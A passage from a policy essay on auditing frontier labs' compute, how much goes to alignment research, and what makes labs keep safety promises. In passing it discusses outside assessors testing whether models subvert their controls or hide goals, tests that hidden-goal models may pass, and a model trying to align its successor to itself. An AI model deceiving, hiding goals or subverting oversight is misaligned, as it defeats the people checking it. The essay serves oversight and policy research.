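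Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information on most of the key evidence, but METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and was free to give its broadest conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't retrace the reasoning, which matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redaction would matter less in an auditor's report on compute, since readers mainly need the totals and the error rate.

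The assessment also showed why it helps to let an outsider read the private version of a report. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

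Anthropic said nothing false in public, but "about 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A company slightly below a limit on capabilities compute would have the same temptation to resolve every doubt in its own favour, and an auditor who saw only the published percentage could not detect this.

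### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

OpenAI has given several outside groups access at once, on narrower terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors in September. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four groups.

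| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with public and unreleased models and training data |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training runs | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own software |
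| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its attempts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their written reasoning |

None of the four is checking how OpenAI divides its compute, but the terms give some idea of what a compute auditor could expect. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce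 can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

That last restriction would make a compute audit unworkable, because most of a lab's research compute goes to work on unreleased models. An auditor would need to be able to publish totals that included those models, even if it didn't name them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives the terms in more detail. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Under the same rule, if an engineer told a compute auditor about a cluster missing from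 the log, the auditor couldn't publish this on the engineer's word alone. The auditor could at least report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limited the conclusions.

In September, Altman had promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot clearly falls short of that promise. Several safety researchers said much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it expects a broader assessment in early 2027. The difference is important for a compute audit because an employee can look through the job database and follow up anything odd, whereas an assessor who must request each record needs to know beforehand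 which ones to ask for.

Goodfire's own work would be hard to classify. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. But debugging a training run usually also improves the model, so Dean and Larsen's rule would probably count much of the compute used for this work as capabilities.

### Cost, trade secrets and gaming

An audit looks inexpensive compared with the compute spending it would check. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year of work. A permanent team of 20 auditors at $1 million each a year would cost $20 million a year, or about 0.05% of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the logging must exist already, since software can't assign jobs to chips without tracking which job is running where. The larger burden would probably fall on researchers, who would have to describe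 their projects and answer questions about them. This would be harder for smaller developers, and a rule could reasonably exempt companies below a certain amount of compute.

The objection about trade secrets is more serious, since an auditor would need to see code and datasets that rivals would pay a lot for. OpenAI's pilot partly addresses this by having assessors work on the company's premises, in a secure environment and on its devices. The published report would contain only percentages, which are of little use to rivals. Rivals might infer from frequent reports when a large training run began, but the company could publish a few months late or average over a quarter. Lifland considers publication desirable but not strictly necessary. A company could give the full figures only to its auditor and a regulator, though outsiders would then learn much less.

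The sample of project descriptions reveals less sensitive information than it may seem to, because it includes only work that the company has classified as having little effect on capabilities. If a company refuses to describe one of these projects, saying that rivals would learn too much, the auditor has good reason to ask whether the project should be classified as capabilities work.

Technical methods may eventually reduce how much an auditor needs to see. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how third parties could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a lab's models or machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by FAR.AI, one of the organisers, lists several approaches. One is recomputation, in which an inspector reruns a small piece of a logged job to see whether it produces the recorded result. Another is the zero-knowledge proof,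 a mathematical way for a company to prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. Sensors in a data centre could also take physical measurements that don't depend on the company's software. These methods can help establish that a job ran as logged, but they are much less help in deciding whether it was capabilities research.

Dean and Larsen warn that the figures could be gamed through deception by executives, conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, or a gradual drift in which staff shape projects to fit the exempt categories. They worry most about misclassified work and compute outside the company, partly because both can happen without an outright lie. They propose that each report state explicitly that the company isn't doing either, so that an executive who signs it can't later use vague categories as an excuse. They also expect chief executives and boards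 to order thorough internal checks before signing, for fear of publishing something false.

That remedy works best against carelessness and wishful labelling, which may be the most common problems. It does little against leaders who have decided to deceive, since they could sign the statement and run the prohibited work on a partner's chips. An auditor would need records from chipmakers and cloud providers to catch them, and those companies have no obligation to share them with another company's auditor.

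## How much compute alignment research should get

Anthropic reported that safety research got 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. An auditor could confirm that figure but not whether it is enough. Outsiders have proposed several times as much. Most of their proposals are based on a comparison or a compromise, and the one detailed economic model depends on assumptions about risk that nobody can yet measure.

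### Proposed shares and caps

The best-known proposal is to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other senior researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to do this in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which the journal Science published in 2024. They argued that without more progress on safety, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk.

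They did not calculate the one-third figure, but described it as comparable to spending on capabilities. It is a share of funding, and it covers work well beyond alignment, such as defences against cyberattacks and influence operations. A lab could meet it while giving safety a much smaller share of its compute, because a lot of safety research depends more on staff time than on chips.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government require labs to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The main purpose is to slow AI progress while letting companies keep earning revenue. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise once auditors had learned to enforce it. A minimum that low would do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it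 on capabilities. The group worked out these ideas in less than a week and called them tentative.

Dean and Larsen would instead cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while safeguard classifiers and other research each rise from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

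If all the "other research" in their example is safety research, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 37%, slightly more than Bengio and Hinton's figure of one third. Much of the increase occurs because total research compute shrinks. If safety research had stayed at 4% of all compute, its share of research compute would still have risen to 17%.

The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a commitment to devote 25% of compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The 25% is the midpoint of a lower-bound estimate that safety accounts for 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs. The score of 205 is roughly where ptd estimates that an AI attack could do as much damage as the worst nuclear accident, which caused about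 $700 billion in damage. By ptd's reckoning, the worst AI attack so far was a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that cost $3 billion to $6 billion, when the strongest public model scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, it grows about 147-fold between 169 and 205, which brings the damage to between $440 billion and $880 billion.

The result depends heavily on the doubling rate, which ptd admits is a great simplification. If danger doubled every 10 points, the trigger would move to about 241, well past the 210 at which ptd expects AI to outperform top experts at nearly everything. The nuclear analogy is also loose, because containment buildings and backup pumps are safeguards, which supports spending on monitoring at least as well as on alignment research. ptd considers 25% obviously too little for such capable models but thinks that companies might accept it and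 that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

| Proposal | Safety research | Capabilities research | Customers | Safety's share of all research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and others | Not set | Not set | Not set | At least a third, in money |
| AI Futures Project | At least 25% | About 5% | At least 70% | About 83% |
| Dean and Larsen, example | Up to 11% | 19% | 51% | Up to 37% |
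| ptd | 25% | Not set | Not set | Depends on the rest |

### Gan's model

The economist Li Gan assumes that a regulator wants more safety research, and asks which other use of compute should be cut to make room for it, and when. Gan models one lab from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its stock of chips doubles every six months.

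The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the probability per month that it happens, if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−knowledge)

State risk builds up every month a model of a given capability is in use. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves total step risk unchanged, but it gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive.

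Knowledge is the accumulated result of safety research, measured by how much it lowers all later risk:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

When safety work gets 5% of a lab's compute, eight months of research halve the hazard that would otherwise remain. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models the lab has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Nearly tripling the share to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%, which shortens the halving time from eight months to six.

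The regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could otherwise overtake the lab. The table shows what the regulator can achieve by taking compute only from customers while capabilities research stays at 50%.

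| Rule | Safety share | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| One constant share | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% halfway through | The rest | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under all three interventions. Concentrating safety research at the start works better because there are fewer chips and the models are weaker then, so customers lose less, and almost all of the danger is still to come. Letting the regulator also cut capabilities research lowers the 51% by less than one percentage point.

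If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to 14%. The total hazard over the period falls by about half in both cases, from 0.29 to 0.15 at 25% and from 1.39 to 0.71 at 75%. The halving is a result of Gan's equations, but the two starting probabilities are inputs.

### Who should give up the compute

Moving compute to alignment research reduces risk more when the compute comes from capabilities research than when it comes from customers, because capabilities progress also slows. But slower progress delays the end of the dangerous period, when the lab no longer needs its capabilities research and can give those chips to customers. Which source requires the smaller sacrifice depends on how many of those chips customers could use.

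Gan calculates the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety research when safety research already has 14.8%. Gan measures services in the model's own units, in which the whole 11.5% limit is 3.61.

| Source of the compute | Reduction in hazard | Services lost | Reduction per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capabilities research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
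| Capabilities research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking extra safety compute from customers is as good as taking it from capabilities research if customers can use 63.5% of all compute once the dangerous period ends. If customers can use more than that, the extra safety compute should come from them. Otherwise, some of it should come from capabilities research too.

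The 63.5% threshold depends heavily on how the lab initially divides its compute. If capabilities research starts with more than 64% of all compute, taking a percentage point from it causes so little delay that safety research should get its compute from there, no matter how much customers could use later. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should get its extra safety compute by slowing capabilities research. But not all of that 73% is capabilities research, so the true share could be below 64%. The corresponding minimum for 2025 was 62%, slightly below 64%.

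The threshold also depends on how quickly extra compute loses value to customers. Gan assumes that quadrupling their compute doubles its value to them. If the value rises more slowly, taking compute from customers who have little left hurts them more, and it becomes better to take compute from capabilities research. Short-run estimates of demand for tokens suggest a much slower rise, which would put the threshold near 60,000%. Since customers can't use more than 100% of the compute, some compute should then always come from capabilities research. Gan cautions that demand may respond more over a longer period.

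### What drives the probabilities

The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and stressed that it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. In the same example, a regime of outside risk assessments cuts the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and chooses the 0.086 in the knowledge equation to match. The productivity of safety research in the model is therefore derived from this example and not from any measurement of actual alignment research.

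Gan also assumes that the danger ends as soon as AI surpasses top experts, perhaps because a system still under control can then help align its successors. In one test where the danger continues, the best constant rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. Gan models a single lab, which obeys the regulator, and represents rivals only through the 12-month deadline.

The 11.5% limit on lost services is a policy choice too. If customers could give up 34.5% of their services, the regulator could lower the 75% to 34%, with a delay of about one month. If they could give up 69.1%, the regulator could lower it to 21%, with a delay of almost three months. These figures assume that customers can use all the freed chips afterwards. Gan's model doesn't identify an ideal safety share, because that share depends on how much service the regulator is willing to take from customers.

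Gan's result about timing is more useful than any of the probabilities. The best rules cut capabilities research mostly at the start. The AI Futures Project disagrees and wants most of the slowdown to come late, when risk is highest and more capable AI can help with alignment. It objects to a constant cap because most of the time gained comes while models are still relatively weak.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast safety research improves. In Gan's baseline, better models make capabilities research ten times as productive by the end of the period but don't improve the productivity of safety research. The case for spending heavily on safety relative to serving customers at the start can reverse only if safety research becomes more than 3.2 times as productive. Its productivity could easily rise that much if AI agents took over most alignment research.

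### Chips, people, ideas and time

OpenAI's Superalignment team had experiments ready and couldn't get the chips to run them, so compute was clearly a constraint at one lab in 2023 and 2024. But the team reportedly had only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. Its shortage is evidence that alignment research should get a larger share than that, and poor evidence that the share should be 25%.

On Epoch AI's median estimate, a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing that among 1,000 safety researchers, a number chosen only for illustration, would give each of them 300, which would cost $3.4 million to $4.2 million to rent for a year. OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of agent use were using agents at a rate of about $1.75 million a year in August 2026, at customer prices. People could hardly design and interpret enough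 experiments to use 300 chips each unless the experiments were very large or agents did most of the work.

Alignment research may be limited more by ideas than by compute. Compute lets researchers test an idea sooner and on a more capable model, but a person or an AI system has to come up with the idea first. OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to safely reach "aligned, full RSI", or recursive self-improvement (Fortune, 2026). Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors thought some problems might need "leaps of progress" and couldn't say whether technical work would solve them in time.

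The table uses the knowledge equation from Gan's model to show how much this matters. The first column is the part of safety learning that requires dedicated compute, and the second is the extra learning from raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8%.

| Learning that needs compute | Extra learning per month | Threshold for taking compute from customers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Gan's baseline) | 36% | 63.5% |
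| 25% | 18% | 75.2% |
| 10% | 7% | 116.0% |

In the last row, tripling the safety share achieves very little, and labs should take compute from capabilities research regardless of how much customers can use. Slowing capabilities research still helps because it gives people more months to think. Someone who believes alignment is short of ideas or trained researchers therefore has less reason to support a safety minimum and more reason to support a cap on capabilities research.

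### Whether agents turn compute into progress

If AI agents can do alignment research, a lab can use compute to make up for a shortage of researchers. The best evidence that agents speed up research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR thinks AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from increasing, but Anthropic had redacted much of the underlying evidence.

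Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when automation, not extra compute, plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

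OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Its experimenters ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025. But The Rundown AI points out that the company's compute had also grown, which makes it hard to tell how much the agents contributed. OpenAI also excluded uncertain outcomes from its charts of how often agents succeed.

These results mostly concern capabilities research, where progress is easy to score. An agent can try hundreds of changes to a training method and keep those that raise a benchmark score. Alignment research often lacks such a score. A model that has learned to hide a goal may pass the same test as one without a hidden goal, and the agent running the test could itself have a hidden goal. A lab could run ten times as many alignment experiments and still depend on a few people to decide which results to believe.

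Agents will probably help most with the parts of alignment research that people can check easily, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave or building the faulty test models used to evaluate detection methods. Labs could use considerably more compute on that work now. Using 25% of their compute on alignment research would also require agents that people trust to plan research and judge its results, and building such agents is close to the problem the research is meant to solve.

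### Safety research that advances capabilities

Giving safety research a larger share of compute slows AI progress less than it appears to if some of that research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project's plan gives 25% of compute to safety research and only 5% to capabilities research. The project guesses that compute spent on safety advances capabilities one fifth as much as compute spent on capabilities research. The 25% would then add the equivalent of another 5%, doubling the effective total for capabilities.

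Gan tested the choice of a constant rule under 13 versions of how safety research works. Uncertainty about how productive the research was, or how well its results carried over to stronger models, made the regulator's choice only slightly worse, while uncertainty about whether it advanced capabilities did much more harm. When Gan also varied several of the model's other assumptions, the regulator's worst error was 7 to 11 percentage points of catastrophe probability in the versions where safety research advanced capabilities, and about 1 point in the others.

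In Gan's model, though, there is some benefit when safety research also improves the product, because customers lose less and the regulator can get more safety research within the same limit. This doesn't help people who mainly want to slow AI development, which is one reason Dean and Larsen count any mixed project as capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project instead proposes requiring companies to publish the results of all work done with the safety allocation, and nearly all the code. A company that used those chips for capabilities research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then only need to check that the company had published, not whether each project was really safety research. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best models and methods in their experiments for fear of leaking them, which would make the results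 less relevant. Under the proposal, auditors could approve exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design.

### A share or an amount

A fixed amount of compute is easy to define, but it becomes a smaller share of the total as the lab grows. OpenAI made this kind of pledge in 2023, when it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. Experiments on the newest models would probably also need more compute, because the models would be larger, so researchers could run fewer experiments with the same chips.

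Gan goes further and assumes that safety learning depends only on safety's share of compute, so a lab with twice the chips and the same share learns no faster. That is reasonable for experiments that have to grow with the frontier model. It is less reasonable for research on small models or for agents reading transcripts, where twice the chips should produce more results.

A percentage cap on capabilities research is much weaker than it looks when a lab's total compute is growing quickly. Suppose a lab cuts capabilities research from 64% to 20% of its compute while its total doubles every six months. After ten months, the 20% is as much compute as the 64% was when the cap began, and the lab probably has better methods for using it. The lab is still progressing more slowly than it would have without the cap.

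Removing the cap at that point would immediately more than triple the compute for capabilities research, if the other chips suited the work. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to another of the AI Futures Project's plans, a US-China deal to pause software progress while both countries build up compute. If the deal broke down, the accumulated chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a problem for international agreements, which may last for years, but thinks it matters less for a US slowdown of about a year.

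A lab could promise safety researchers a minimum number of chip-hours each quarter, which would protect them if the company suddenly needed compute elsewhere. It could also promise a minimum ratio of safety to capabilities research compute, so that their allocation would grow with the lab. Unlike a share of all compute, this ratio doesn't fall when the company buys chips only to serve more customers.

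### The case against a quota

The AI Futures Project has proposed shares of compute for alignment research, but it would prefer a limit on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's plans, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps an average of 1% a month per company. That is a very high risk to allow. The project notes that US aviation rules require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. But under a risk limit, companies would get credit for safety measures that don't count towards a compute quota. For example, if a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, the most urgent step would be to stop using that model, but the company could meet a 25% quota without doing so.

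A constant percentage also does not adjust to circumstances. Lifland distinguishes unconditional limits, such as a 10% cap on compute for AI research, from limits that apply only when a risk assessment or capability test shows they are needed. A conditional rule can exempt a company that has shown its models to be safe. But it depends much more on the judgment of whoever runs the test, and companies will pressure assessors to find their models harmless.

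The main argument for a quota is that outsiders can check it. *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, a forum post, argues that catching a company that misreports its compute is "easier than detecting hidden risks in inscrutable matrices". The AI Futures Project adds that a percentage quota applies equally to every frontier company. A government could use a biased risk assessment to punish a company it disliked, but would find that harder to do with a quota. A limit on risk may also give companies little reason to fund alignment research that produces results only years later, and a quota would support some of that research.

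Whether compliance can be checked still depends on how carefully lawmakers write the rule. In December 2026 a California state senator introduced a bill that would cap the largest developers' compute for frontier AI research from April 2027, at a percentage not yet decided. It would also let a state agency set a minimum for safety. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but identifies several ways around the cap. Developers could choose how to measure their compute and might use smaller models, which the bill exempts, for their research. Independent verification of their figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

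For now, the AI Futures Project recommends a trial in which labs give safety a minimum of roughly 5% to 20% of their total compute. Anthropic's 6% of research compute is about 3.6% of its total, so reaching 5% would require an increase of less than half. Researchers could then report which experiments they ran with the extra chips and whether they ran out of chips or ideas first.

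## What makes a lab keep its promises

A safety minimum like the one the AI Futures Project wants to try would be a voluntary promise unless a law made it binding. OpenAI made such a promise in 2023, and the team counting on it got little of the compute. Nobody outside the company could order it to release the chips, so the result depended on who could impose consequences for refusing. Employees can do that by leaving or going public, directors by replacing the chief executive, and governments by going to court. Competition mostly discourages labs from keeping such promises, because a lab that alone keeps a promise that slows it down gives its rivals time to catch up.

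### The threat to leave

Frontier labs rely on a fairly small number of people who know how to train their models, and rivals will gladly hire them. A company has to listen if enough of these people threaten to leave at once. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days.

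This episode is the clearest example of staff power over a frontier lab, and the staff used that power to bring back Altman, the chief executive, after the board that supervised him dismissed him. Many of them admired him, and many held shares that they had expected to sell soon at a high price, in a sale that his dismissal put in doubt. Employees with that much equity are less likely to threaten to quit to make the company keep a promise that costs it money.

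Safety researchers have much less leverage on their own. No launch depended on the Superalignment team, so when Leike and Sutskever resigned, OpenAI could close the team instead of providing the promised compute to keep the other members. The people with the best claim to that compute had then either left or moved to other managers.

Leike called the pledge a retention tool. That motive explains why a company might promise compute, but it gives the company less reason to deliver it. The promise helps keep researchers as soon as it is announced, and they need months to find out whether they will get the chips. OpenAI got ten months of Leike's work on the team before he gave up.

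### Public resignations and open letters

Employees who go public can reach people who have more power over the company than they do. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly announced their departures, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril". Their reasons differed, so the resignations did not amount to a single demand that a company could accept or refuse.

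Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September had a much larger effect. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter got more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. Coxon had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, so critics could hardly say he didn't know how the models were built. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown the same week, but he had already signed a statement on slowing AI development in July, so Coxon's letter was at most one of his reasons.

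In June 2024 a group of insiders asked AI companies for a "right to warn". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former OpenAI employees among the signatories, and two from Google DeepMind. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted protection for people who disclose confidential information publicly after every other channel has failed. Platformer complained that they called OpenAI reckless but offered few details, which was partly unavoidable because their confidentiality agreements covered those details.

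The companies did not adopt the whole list, but parts of it later appeared in Anthropic's policy on reporting concerns and in California law. No lab is known to have promised the last item, protection for going public with confidential information. A safety team would need that protection to tell the public how many chips it had received.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, had about a hundred times as many signatories. There were 1,134 on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz's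 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI supported the letter's aim.

A letter puts little pressure on a chief executive who signs it. In 2024 the signatories made demands of their employers, while in 2026 employers and staff jointly asked the government to prepare for something that might be needed later. The 2026 letter didn't require the companies supporting it to give up any compute. It may still have helped lab leaders propose a slowdown that autumn, because they knew many of their staff would support one.

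Former employees have also appealed to officials whose approval a company needed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* covers a 2025 letter in which former OpenAI staff and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring. The attorneys general allowed a revised version but obtained 20 concessions. California's inquiry had begun about a year before the letter, so it is hard to tell how much the former staff contributed.

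### Exit agreements and dismissals

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kahn reports that the agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that this non-disparagement clause existed. OpenAI could take back vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, from anyone who broke the agreement, and employees heard that they would also lose it if they refused to sign. For a researcher with $2 million in vested equity, even a 10% chance of enforcement is an expected loss of $200,000.

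After the news site Vox published the terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and promised to fix the agreements for past and new employees. Within days the company released most former staff from the non-disparagement terms.

Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never enforced the clause, the clause could still have kept people quiet. The Superalignment team's trouble getting compute began in 2023, but the public learned about it only in May 2024, within days of learning about the exit terms. Kahn's sources still asked for anonymity, some because they feared losing equity.

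OpenAI upheld its confidentiality rules, which it can enforce by dismissing people. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and an ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner has said that after a major security incident he sent the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from spies, and that the personnel department gave him an official warning for it.

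Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives the explanations that two of them say they received:

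- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and that she later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The Information had reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra. In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking those concerns and wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

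OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company publicly gave no specifics.

Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish evidence about individuals, and a well-meaning researcher can still mishandle secrets. But the dismissals could frighten other staff either way. An employee who doesn't know what, if anything, Korbak did wrong can't know how much it is safe to tell an outside evaluator, and will probably say less than the rules allow. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly that for now the labs alone decide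 what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI included METR among its first embedded assessors in November.

### Boards and trustees

A board has the most direct power to enforce a promise of compute. Directors can ask how many chips a team has received, instruct the chief executive to supply the rest, and dismiss him if he refuses. OpenAI's directors tried only dismissal, and they did so because of concerns about Altman's honesty, not compute.

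Before the dismissal, Sutskever had assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman. In the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the directors pressed Altman on a call to admit a pattern of deception, and he answered, "I can't change my personality." Citing his phone records, Altman said he then spent more than twelve hours a day on calls from his house. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they had not prepared staff or investors for his removal and could not keep the company together without their support.

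Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats in the settlement, according to Fortune (2024). An inquiry into the affair followed, but board members heard its results in oral briefings, and OpenAI never published a report. Altman said every director who joined after his return had received the briefing. Someone with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the New Yorker that doubts about the inquiry might make another one necessary.

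Dismissing a chief executive is too drastic a remedy for most broken promises. If the board had received quarterly reports on how many chips the Superalignment team was getting, it could have asked Altman to make up any shortfall from what the company had promised. He would have found it much harder to rally 700 employees against that request.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave its directors clearer duties. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel document from Delaware. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, the most important concession is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. The campaign's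 earlier *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) also says that the foundation can halt a model's release and that the foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors.

These are real powers, but it isn't clear that they cover compute. If dividing chips between alignment research and products is a safety decision, the directors must ignore the lost revenue. If it is an ordinary budget decision, they may weigh that revenue as any company's directors would. Executives draw up the budget and have an obvious reason to treat the division as an ordinary budget decision.

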